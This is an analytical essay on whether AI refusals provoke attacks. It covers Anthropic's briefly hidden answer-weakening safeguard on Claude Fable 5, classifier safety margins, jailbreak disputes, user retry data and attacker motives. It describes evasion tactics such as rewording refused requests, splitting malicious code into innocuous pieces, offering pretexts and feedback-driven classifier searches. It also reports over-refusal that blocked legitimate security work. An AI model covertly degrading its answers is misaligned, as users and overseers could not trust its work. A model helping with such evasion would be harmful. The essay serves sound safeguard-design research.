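A developer can safely tell a user what triggered a refusal when fixing the trigger also removes the problem, as with Activision's security checks. Similarly, a Reddit moderator can say that a post lacks a required label, because a user who adds the label has complied with the rule. But a user who removes the suspicious detail from a dangerous request may still have the same aim.

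When users aren't told what triggered a refusal, those with harmless requests have to guess, but an appeal can make up for part of this. The reviewer can see the trigger and correct a mistaken refusal without revealing it, and the correction could also help the developer improve the classifier. Attackers can appeal too, but each appeal takes time and draws attention to their account.

Appeals have to be quick to reduce circumvention. A security engineer who is blocked mid-task and has to wait a week for a decision will probably have reworded the request or switched to another product long before then.

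## Hidden safeguards in AI products and the case of Claude Fable 5

Users can appeal against a safeguard only if they know it has acted. Claude Fable 5 launched with visible safeguards on some subjects and a hidden one on another. After about a day, Anthropic agreed to make the hidden safeguard visible. It also explained why it had hidden the safeguard, and part of that explanation can be tested using the company's later updates.

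### Two kinds of safeguard at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside the less restricted Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of vetted organisations could use. Fable 5's safety classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival). The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged requests instead, and users could see the switch. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included such a switch.

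These filters were deliberately broad. Anthropic later acknowledged that they blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" triggered a switch.

A fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier language models, the most advanced kind, including training infrastructure and the design of specialised chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up rivals whose safety measures might be weaker than its own. It did not mention this safeguard in its launch announcement and described it only in the system card, a 319-page document of test results and safety disclosures. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original text, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic expected them to affect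 about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

That is a tiny share overall but perhaps a large one for the organisations concerned. If they sent about as many requests as others did, Anthropic would have weakened its responses to about 30% of their requests (0.03 divided by 0.1). They were probably heavy users, which would make the share lower.

Some news reports misdescribed how the hidden safeguard worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable 5 would default to a less capable model, but only the visible safeguards did that. Under the hidden one, Fable 5 kept answering, but Anthropic limited the quality of its answers. The system card listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or lightly retraining a small part of it. The version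 revised on 11 June (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) calls this "runtime modification" and adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

A user who falls back to Opus 4.8 gets that model's best answer. With the hidden safeguard, nobody outside Anthropic knew how much worse an answer would be, or in what way. Anthropic wrote that the model would still respond helpfully, and there is no evidence that it inserted errors on purpose, but users could not check.

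### The backlash

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came from open-source researchers and from AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, was appalled at losing access "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly.

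Other critics objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while barring everyone else from doing so. Telling users about the restriction would not have satisfied him. Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

On 10 June Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff".

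If people mainly resent visible restrictions, the biology and cybersecurity filters should have caused more anger than the hidden safeguard, since they affected far more users. Users did complain about those filters, but Anthropic kept the broad biology filter until August. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the hidden safeguard affected AI researchers, who have large audiences on social media and saw a competitor holding them back. Still, the case shows that developers can't rely on hiding a restriction to prevent anger once people learn about it.

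Few of the critics can have received a weakened answer, because the safeguard affected little traffic and they spoke up quickly. They were reacting to a threat to their own or other people's freedom, which Brehm's theory allows for. They responded by complaining and avoiding the model. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the launch, reports that friends of its author who work on AI safety were very hesitant to use Fable 5, because almost none of them could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard. None of the coverage describes anyone attacking the safeguard in retaliation, but this means little because the safeguard stayed hidden only briefly.

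People also reacted differently to the visible filters. One commenter on the essay, whose harmless question about debugging set off the cybersecurity classifier, found the block "very jarring" and was surprised to feel offended. He asked again in a new conversation and got the help he wanted. Another, whose question about psychological testing was blocked, wrote that the filters were so oversensitive that he couldn't really take offence. Two anecdotes can't show how users react in general, but the second suggests that a filter may feel less personal when it is obviously indiscriminate.

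### The safety margin

Anthropic defended its original choice by arguing, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust." Making them robust takes time. Hidden safeguards could be narrower, so the company could release the model quickly and still have very few false positives.

The argument depends on what Anthropic calls a safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers deliberately block. A user who gets slightly past the classifier ends up in this band and gains nothing dangerous. A wider band forces an attacker to get further past the classifier, but it also blocks more honest users.

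Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and dangerous ones should score 80 or more. If attackers who study the blocks can lower a request's score by 15 points, the developer has to block everything from 65 upwards, including the harmless requests between 65 and 80. If attackers learn less from a hidden safeguard and can lower the score by only five points, the developer can start blocking at 75. If harmless requests are spread evenly between 65 and 80, concealment removes two-thirds of those false positives.

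Later events suggest that visible safeguards don't have to stay as broad as they were at launch. Anthropic made its large cut in biology fallbacks in August without hiding anything. It rewrote the classifier's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses to allow, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Most of the original breadth therefore came from a shortage of time. Anthropic has said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

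The safeguard on frontier AI development is a more direct test because Anthropic first hid it and then made it visible. After the change, the company warned that users might see more false positives. One commenter on the essay reported being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. But by September, according to Anthropic's help page, frontier AI development was among the three categories with the lowest false positive rates, so the visible safeguard had become fairly precise within three months.

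Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September, also shows that a wider margin need not mean more false positives. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that Anthropic chose a wider margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, yet the safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. This can happen if the classifier gets better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, so that fewer harmless requests score high enough to fall within the margin. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Part of that drop came from a policy change that let users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities.

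Concealment therefore seems to have given Anthropic speed rather than a lasting gain in precision. Even the short-term gain is hard to verify, because Anthropic published no false positive rate for the hidden version. The figure of 0.03% covers all affected requests, whether or not the classifier was right about them. Anthropic also has not published the number of attacks on either version.

### A disputed jailbreak and an export ban

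Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its visible safeguards. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that Fable 5 had not produced some of the published answers and that the others contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also distinguished persuading a model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly all models, from defeating the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects.

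Pliny was already known for jailbreaking AI models, so Fable 5's strictness is unlikely to have been the main motive. The release of a famous new model was probably reason enough. Fable 5 was unusually capable, unusually strict and heavily publicized from the day it launched, so even a complete count of attacks could not show how many its strictness caused.

The bypass by Amazon researchers had much greater consequences. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related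 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had reached only the safety margin. In one case, Fable 5 had produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

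A wide margin makes such minor jailbreaks more common. If a classifier blocks 10 dangerous kinds of task and 30 harmless ones, and people are equally likely to get past it on any of them, three-quarters of the successes will be harmless. A company that widens its margin for safety may therefore appear to have a less secure model, because people can claim a jailbreak on more tasks. Anthropic had an interest in calling this jailbreak minor, but its comparison with other models is more informative than the fact that a bypass occurred.

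The company nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

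Here an attack led to a tighter restriction, as happened when Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3. Someone who saw only that attacks and restrictions had increased together might conclude that the restrictions had provoked the attacks.

Anthropic also invites some attacks. Before the launch, it ran a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Outside participants spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. This should increase the number of attempts but reduce the harm they do, because the company hears about successes first. It also gives skilled hobbyists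 a legitimate use for what they find. By September, Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 in the most severe category.

### The case for concealment

Anthropic disclosed the hidden safeguard the day it took effect, so users could know it existed even though they couldn't tell when it acted. Call of Duty players similarly know that Activision uses decoys. The case therefore can't show how people respond to a safeguard nobody has heard of. One commenter on the essay pointed out that Anthropic could easily have kept quiet. Another replied that some Anthropic researchers would have objected, and that a later leak would have hurt the company's reputation ten times more.

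The best argument for concealment is that attackers learn less from a vague result than from a clear one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes this argument while opposing the policy. It cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which an automated search used feedback from blocks to defeat Anthropic's classifiers. Such a search is much harder when the only sign of failure is a slightly worse answer.

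A hidden safeguard is harder to detect when the weakening is less obvious. Suppose an unweakened model gives a brilliant answer to a hard question 10% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, while a weakened model gives only ordinary answers. The unweakened model would give 29 ordinary answers in a row about 5% of the time (0.9^29), so an attacker would need to see roughly that many to be fairly confident that the safeguard had acted. With a visible notice, the attacker would know after one answer. If the unweakened model gave brilliant answers 90% of the time, two ordinary answers would be enough.

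Commenters on the essay disagreed about whether concealment would stop a capable attacker. One expected a foreign government's experts to learn to recognise weakened answers within hours, so that only ordinary people would be fooled. Another pointed out that Anthropic can more easily catch anyone who sends hundreds of suspicious requests. But honest users who want the model's best work also ask the same question repeatedly and keep the best answer, so they might look like attackers. Concealment probably slows an attacker's search without preventing it, and it works best when the weakened answers are hardest to tell from good ones.

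One question in the essay is why Anthropic did not use hidden weakening for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous, if it resists jailbreaks better. Anthropic has not answered this directly. One possible reason is that a weakened answer from Fable 5 might still contain something dangerous, whereas the company had already judged Opus 4.8 safe enough to release. Hidden weakening would also be risky for people defending their own systems. If it made the model miss flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital might conclude that there were none.

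### What honest users lose

An honest researcher is just as uncertain as an attacker about whether the safeguard has acted, and has much less reason to run 29 tests to find out. If the model gives poor advice on an experiment, the researcher may abandon a good idea or publish a wrong result. If outside testers found that Fable 5 scored worse on a benchmark than Anthropic had reported, the company could blame the safeguard, and nobody else could check.

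Users also can't report a false positive they don't know about. According to the essay, complaints about earlier Claude models helped make their classifiers more precise, and a hidden safeguard cuts off this information. A hidden safeguard could also grow broader over time without outsiders noticing. The commenter who was switched to Opus 4.8 while checking a paper's mathematics wrote that the answer was good enough that he would not have known about the switch without the notice.

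A hidden safeguard can make users suspicious of many more answers than it weakens. If Anthropic weakens three of every 10,000 answers and another 500 are poor for ordinary reasons, a user who blames the safeguard for a poor answer will be wrong more than 99% of the time. But at an organisation where Anthropic weakens 3,000 of every 10,000 answers and 5% of the rest are poor anyway, the safeguard would be responsible for about nine out of ten poor answers. Users who don't know which group they belong to have some reason to suspect the safeguard whenever they get a poor answer. Such suspicion helped the defenders in the Tularosa experiment, where a warning about decoys led one attacker to suspect every machine, but a company that wants customers to rely on its product needs to avoid it.

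Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* is more concerned about what a company could do with the same method. Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave, rules out secretly withholding effort. Anthropic plausibly broke that commitment without changing the constitution, by altering the model's behaviour after training. A company could make a model less honest in the same way, on one subject or only with members of one political party, and outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought proposes that AI companies pledge not to alter answers secretly, so that employees would have a clear reason to speak out if their company broke the pledge. It also wants companies to publish standards that cover the whole product, not just the trained model.

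hadad (2026), in *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively*, argues that the best refusal is a simple block that the user is told about, or a plain message declining the request. The essay is mainly about AI agents that take action against their users, for instance by locking them out of their own systems. It warns that an outsider could set off such a response on purpose to harm somebody else. The same danger applies to hidden weakening, and the victim would not know that anything had happened.

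### Silent switching at OpenAI

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in September 2025. Early that month it announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models that reason at length before answering. Later in the month, users who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many of them were attached to, noticed that other models were answering some of their emotional or sensitive messages. ChatGPT displayed no notice of the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then explained that the system chose a model for each message and that users could learn which model was active by asking.

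Anthropic's critics learned about its safeguard from a document, but ChatGPT users worked out from the answers that a different model was responding. People who talk to one model every day may notice quickly when another replaces it. A company that relies on concealment therefore has to make changes too subtle for regular users to notice.

OpenAI has since used switching for cybersecurity as well. When it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it began sending high-risk cybersecurity requests to the older GPT-5.2. Its coding tool now has a retry option that lets users choose whether to switch to a weaker model.

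| Measure | What answers the user? | Does the user get a notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity fallback | An older model | Yes |
| Fable 5's first safeguard on frontier AI development | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | No |
| ChatGPT's switching in September 2025 | A different model | No, but the user can ask |
| Retry option in OpenAI's coding tool | A weaker model, if the user chooses it | Yes |

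Both companies became more open about switching after users complained. This shows what customers will tolerate, but not whether notices attract attacks, because neither company has published the number of attempted attacks before and after the change.

### Trusted access

Hiding a safeguard does not make it better at distinguishing an authorised security test from a crime. Anthropic notes that both can involve finding a way into a network, taking control of more of it and writing code to exploit its flaws, and that the difference depends on who is doing the work and whether they have permission.

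Trusted-access programmes try to establish this in advance. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets approved professionals use Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of Fable 5.1, for biological research. Its Cyber Verification Program relaxes some safeguards on less capable models for defensive security work, and in September Anthropic planned to add Mythos models to it.

These programmes serve the professionals who are most likely to become capable attackers when wrongly blocked. Once approved, they have no block to get around. Vetting could also make the remaining attempts easier to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people a month keep trying after a block, of whom 900 are frustrated professionals and 100 mean harm. If 800 of the professionals get approved access and stop, half of the remaining 200 people mean harm, compared with a tenth before. The developer could then investigate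 persistent users much more efficiently.

Nobody has published figures on whether trusted access has reduced attacks. Trusted access also leaves many people out. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only US organisations could use it, and a student or independent researcher may struggle to prove a professional need. A vetted user can still misuse the model or have their account stolen.

Vetting would not have solved the problem with frontier AI development. The people Anthropic wanted to slow down in that field were real professionals at rival companies, and checking their identities would only have confirmed this.

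### A legal duty to explain

In the European Union, some companies must explain their restrictions whether or not explanations encourage evasion. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, such as social networks, which store information that users provide. If a service removes a post, makes a post less visible, or suspends an account because the content is illegal or breaks its terms, it must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. In that statement, the service must mention any use of automated systems in the decision and explain how the user can challenge the decision.

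The duty also covers shadow bans, in which a platform makes a user's posts or account harder to find without telling them. Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, sued the social network X after it limited the visibility of his account without giving him a proper explanation. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had breached the Act.

The Act makes an exception for deceptive commercial content spread in bulk. Platforms must therefore explain their actions to ordinary users but not to spammers, who would learn from each explanation.

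Article 17 probably does not cover hidden weakening of a chatbot's answers. It protects users against restrictions on information they have provided, while a chatbot company that weakens an answer is restricting what its own model produces. The article could apply to features that let users store or publish their own material, if those features count as hosting. Extending it to chatbot answers would have made the first version of Anthropic's safeguard unlawful in the EU. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a "specific" reason means only the rule the user broke or also the detail that triggered the classifier.

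## Whether refusals raise attacks on AI systems: the direct evidence

No before-and-after counts of attacks are available from the AI companies, so the direct evidence on refusals comes from interviews with people who attack models, public chat logs, reports on malicious users, and a few products that abruptly changed their limits.

### Why people attack language models

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and lasted nearly an hour on average. The researchers began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each to suggest others. The group included security testers, professors, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

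Most of the attackers Inie and colleagues studied targeted models in their own time because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Many were curious about what a model would do, and many wanted to expose weaknesses because they worried about the harm fragile systems could cause. Some did it for a living or hoped to, and others liked the attention their posts attracted. Inie and colleagues did not identify anger at being refused as a main motive.

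Restrictions still mattered to these people because the goal of the game was to get around them. One participant defined the activity as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. Others set themselves challenges, such as getting a model to suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. A refusal can attract such people without annoying them, and a more polite refusal would presumably attract them just as much.

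*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that Alex Albert, a 22-year-old student who ran a website collecting jailbreaks, also saw a refusal as a puzzle, and that solving it felt to him like unlocking the next level. The same article describes a professor with a different motive. ChatGPT would not predict the winner of a basketball tournament, so he used a jailbreak to see whether its forecast would reveal a bias.

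The clearest statement of reactance comes from Pliny the Liberator, the jailbreaker who later claimed to have bypassed Fable 5. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat in *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), adding that it makes him obsessively persistent. But he also spoke of beating well-funded researchers, spreading awareness of what AI can do, and freeing the models. He had broken both models he found easy and models he found hard, and he published a jailbreak for GPT-4o about four hours after its launch. He seems to attack every important new model, however strict it is.

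These accounts cover about 30 people, and only Pliny plainly says that a prohibition spurs him on. Inie and colleagues deliberately studied people who shared their methods openly and meant no harm, so criminals are missing. The accounts also leave out everyone who met a refusal, felt annoyed and gave up. People are also unreliable judges of their own motives, and it is more flattering to say they can't resist a challenge than to say they wanted attention.

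A few people can still influence many others. One of Inie's participants estimated that at most a dozen people on Twitter drove all the activity, while Albert's newsletter gained several thousand followers within months. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that many of the researchers interviewed had taken up the subject because they saw users get around safeguards and post the results, not because a model had refused their own requests.

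### What users do next

Chat logs record users' behaviour rather than their stated motives. Two large public collections are WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting researchers publish their conversations, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a website where people try out different models.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used them to estimate whether a refusal makes people stop. Simply comparing refused and answered requests would mislead, because people who ask for risky things tend to have shorter conversations whatever the model replies. But language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model will sometimes refuse one person's request and answer a nearly identical one from someone else. Which person gets the refusal is close to random. Kireyev compared such conversations and adjusted for the content and riskiness of the first message.

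He obtained precise enough estimates for 13 samples, each covering one model on one set of users. In seven, a refusal reduced the share of users who sent another message by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. In the other six, a refusal had no clear effect. The only sizeable increase, 8.2 points for an old version of GPT-3.5, could easily be due to chance because a few people supplied many of the conversations.

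Kireyev then had an AI model classify what the users who carried on wrote next. Across the 13 samples there were about 22,200 conversations that began with a refusal. For every 1,000 of them, his counts work out as follows:

| What the user did after the refusal | Conversations per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more in that conversation | 863 |
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 70 |
| Tried a jailbreak-style tactic, such as manipulation or threats | 23 |
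| Sent a blank message | 18 |
| Changed the subject, complained or did something else | 26 |

Most people stopped after a refusal, and undisguised retries outnumbered attempts at evasion by three to one. But refusals may have increased the number of attacks. About 17% of follow-ups after a refusal, counting blank messages, used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with about 6.5% after an answer. In the seven samples with a clear effect, refusals cut the number of people who continued by between 24% and 51%. That leaves about half to three-quarters as many people, and if the overall percentages apply to these samples, they used jailbreak tactics at 2.6 times the rate. This would mean 1.3 to 2 times as many jailbreak attempts as there would have been without refusals.

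That estimate is probably too high. Kireyev matched requests when he measured whether people continued the conversation, but not when he compared what they wrote. The conversations with refusals contained riskier requests, and people who make riskier requests are more likely to use jailbreaks whether or not they are refused. Someone who has just received a full answer also has no refusal to get around. The useful comparison would be between two ways of refusing.

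Kireyev has a little evidence on how the length of a refusal affects continued use. With one version of GPT-4, short refusals reduced it by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6. The margins of error overlap, and the model may have given longer refusals to different kinds of requests. Even if the difference is real, it could mean that longer refusals keep people engaged or that they give people more to argue with.

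### Leaving the conversation without giving up

Some of the 863 who stopped may have tried again in a new conversation, where Kireyev could not follow them. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues, 2026) collected 275,635 requests for fiction from WildChat and linked those that were edited versions of each other, even across conversations. In 94% of cases, the earlier version was in a different conversation, so measuring persistence within single conversations will miss most of it.

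The models refused about 23% of sexually explicit story requests and 2% of the rest. After a refusal, 17% of users' next sensitive requests were exact repeats sent within two hours. After an answer, 8% were, since people also resend a request to get a different story. The comparison is within the same users, so the difference does not simply reflect who gets refused. Refusals seem to have roughly doubled exact repetition, and for the average user about 36% of the repeats got past the refusal. Laurin's experiments suggest that people most resent restrictions that, like these, don't always hold, but resending a message takes so little effort that people don't need to be resentful to do it.

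Jailbreaks followed a different pattern. Deshmukh and colleagues found that when a chain of edited requests contained a jailbreak, it appeared in the first request 83% of the time. They conclude that people who use jailbreaks usually start with one rather than turning to one after a refusal. Their method may exaggerate this because it links requests by comparing their opening words. A user who responded to a refusal by putting a long jailbreak in front of the same story would appear to have started a new chain. Users who started with a jailbreak might also have learned to do so from refusals of earlier stories.

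Long chains of attempts are weak evidence of provocation. People who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories made chains 1.78 times as long for the explicit ones. Among chains with no refusals, the explicit ones were still 1.54 times as long, so most of the extra persistence came from interest in the subject.

Both studies mostly describe hobbyists and testers using models from 2023 to 2025, when refusals were often inconsistent. WildChat may also have attracted people who wanted to make forbidden requests without using their own account. Neither study can distinguish an honest rephrasing from a disguised one, because the difference depends on what the user intends to do with the answer.

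### Malicious users

The companies' threat reports cover the people missing from the interviews. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reports that government-backed hackers and others made basic attempts to jailbreak Gemini, using prompts anyone could find online. According to BitDegree's *Gemini AI Targeted*, some attackers repeated a request or varied it slightly, and the safeguards stopped them. State hackers have the skill to do better, so presumably they tried what was easy and then used other tools.

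Later in 2025, Joyce, who heads Google's threat intelligence group, described an attacker who came back after a refusal with an innocent-sounding reason for the request. The pretext worked, and the attacker kept using it for other requests. The refusal did lead to further attempts, and one success made later ones easier. But the attacker wanted the help from the beginning, so the case fits blocked demand better than reactance.

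OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a similar case among Russian-speaking criminals. When the model refused openly malicious requests, the operator asked instead for separate pieces of code that looked less suspicious. Each piece was less useful than a finished tool, so the safeguard may have slowed the operator without stopping the work. The company's October 2025 report found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities.

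In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) cites this user as an example of someone who did not rely on a single AI model. A refusal from one company is only a minor inconvenience to someone who uses several models.

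These reports can't show how malicious users typically respond to refusals. The companies choose which cases to publish, and they don't report how many people they refused or how many of those tried again. The reports are unlikely to include users who gave up after one refusal, and they can't include users whose disguise was never detected.

### Three products that changed their limits

AI Dungeon is a game in which a language model continues whatever story the player writes. In April 2021 its maker, Latitude, began testing a filter meant to stop sexual content involving children, and told players that staff might read flagged stories, even private ones. *Wired* reported that the filter had mistakenly flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Many players complained or cancelled their subscriptions, and members of the community later built NovelAI, a rival that promised privacy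 and freedom from such filters.

This is the best-known case of users rebelling against an AI filter, but several things changed at once. Players were angry that strangers were reading their private stories, and in the same week they learned that a security flaw had exposed those stories. Nobody published a count of attempts to evade the filter. The visible response was that players complained and left, as Anthropic's critics did over the hidden safeguard on Fable 5.

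Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, has blocked sexual content since it opened to the public in 2022. Tens of thousands of users signed a petition against the filter. Some of them presumably also tried to get round it, but the petition doesn't show how many. The service was also growing very quickly in its first year, so complaints and evasion would both have risen even if the average user had minded the filter no more than before.

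Weak limits can allow widespread misuse, as happened with xAI's chatbot, Grok. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexualised images, and it complied. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. In January xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

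This happened without a refusal to provoke it. Users made many of the requests in public replies, where others could see that they worked and copy them, and the publicity brought in more people, so the figure can't be treated as the normal level of demand. It also can't be compared with the number of attempts after the restrictions, because it counts images produced, but it gives a sense of scale. If a visible safeguard had stopped 99% of such requests, users irritated by it would have had to make a hundred times as many to do the same damage.

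### Provocation or displacement?

People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves don't have to get past anyone's safeguards, because they can alter the model so that it no longer refuses. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) analysed 8,608 repositories of models modified in this way. In tests on a sample, the modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests and the originals with 19%.

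The number of repositories for models without refusals shows that many people want them, but it is a bad measure of attacks. Many repositories are repackaged copies of the same model in different sizes, and one modification can serve thousands of users, most of whom may want nothing worse than violent fiction. The people who make these models are attacking a safeguard, because they remove it permanently, while their users are choosing another product.

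Security workers say false positives push them towards the same products. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's usual commercial model refused to help investigate the break-in. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Bianco, who works for the security company Cisco Talos, argues that defenders need a model on hand that won't refuse them, since attackers can already pick one.

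An Estonian engineer who blogs as techtipsy had the same experience on a smaller scale. Anthropic's coding tool found a security flaw in his own product that needed a one-line fix, but a safeguard then stopped it from continuing. He could have applied for verified access, but that meant waiting several working days and handing over an identity document. In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), he describes using the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to confirm and fix the flaw.

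He was clearly angry, and a safeguard had stopped him before. Yet he did not describe trying to jailbreak the model that had blocked him. He had work to finish, and a substitute could do it. Brehm's theory predicts this response when something else meets the same need, but a calm engineer would have done the same. Italian programmers went to more trouble to regain access to ChatGPT in 2023, when the alternatives were worse.

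Displacement looks like success to the developer because attack volume falls when frustrated users leave. The effect on harm depends on who left. When a defender moves to a less restricted model, the developer loses a customer and the defender loses some time. When a criminal moves, the original safeguard prevents harm only to the extent that the other model is less capable. Good open-weight models weaken both the case for blocking what they already offer and the motive for attacking models that still block it. Skilled attackers would then concentrate on what only the most capable models can do, so a product could receive fewer but, on average, more dangerous attacks.

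### Attacks by invitation

The largest well-documented bursts of jailbreaking came from competitions that invited people to try it. HackAPrompt, held in 2023, drew about 2,800 people who submitted more than 600,000 prompts. In a 2025 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded.

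Anthropic has used challenges to test its classifiers. In the first, it offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking, and none found one. In February 2025 the company put a newer version online for a week and invited anyone to beat eight levels. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats over roughly 3,700 hours. Four passed every level, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid $55,000.

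That works out at about 11 hours and nearly 900 chats per person, against a system that blocked almost everything they tried. Visible failure clearly doesn't make everyone give up, at least when there is money and recognition to be won. But these people had volunteered to be blocked, so their persistence doesn't show how an ordinary user reacts to a refusal. The number of attempts also depended on the prize, the publicity and the rules. Including these attempts in a chart of attacks would make the most carefully tested safeguards look the most provocative.

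The challenges provide better evidence about the success rate. About 1% of a keen, self-selected group beat the public demonstration within a week. A safeguard would be in real danger if it provoked a few hundred people to work that hard, but not if it provoked a few thousand to rephrase a request twice.

Pliny, who leads a collective of 28 hackers who test AI systems, turned down an Anthropic challenge, according to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*. If a strong block were enough to provoke him, he should have accepted this challenge, which was well publicised and offered a reward.

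### The missing experiment

An AI company could settle much of this with a randomised experiment that blocks the same requests for everyone and varies only the notice. One group might see a bare refusal, another the rule behind it, and a third the rule and either a way to appeal or a safer alternative. Each user would get the same kind of notice throughout.

The company would assign each user a notice at their first block and compare everyone assigned, including those who never came back. Comparing only the users who continued would be misleading, because an irritating notice might drive away the mildly interested and leave a more determined group. The main outcome would be the share of users who deliberately tried to get past the safeguard in any conversation over the following month. Graders who didn't know which notice a user had seen would have to separate these attempts from honest clarifications.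 The company would also count dangerous answers, appeals, and users who left.

Such an experiment has to be large. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

users, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who persist under the two notices. If 5% normally persist and a harsher notice raises that to 5.5%, n is about 31,000. For a rise to 6%, it is about 8,100. A popular chatbot could reach either number quickly, but an outside researcher could not.

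Harm is much harder to measure than persistence. Suppose only one in 50 persistent users gets a dangerous answer, so that 0.1% of blocked users do. To detect a 10% increase in that figure, the company would need about 1.6 million users in each group. In practice it would have to measure attempts, estimate the success rate separately, and multiply the two. It should also check whether the extra attempts came from skilled people.

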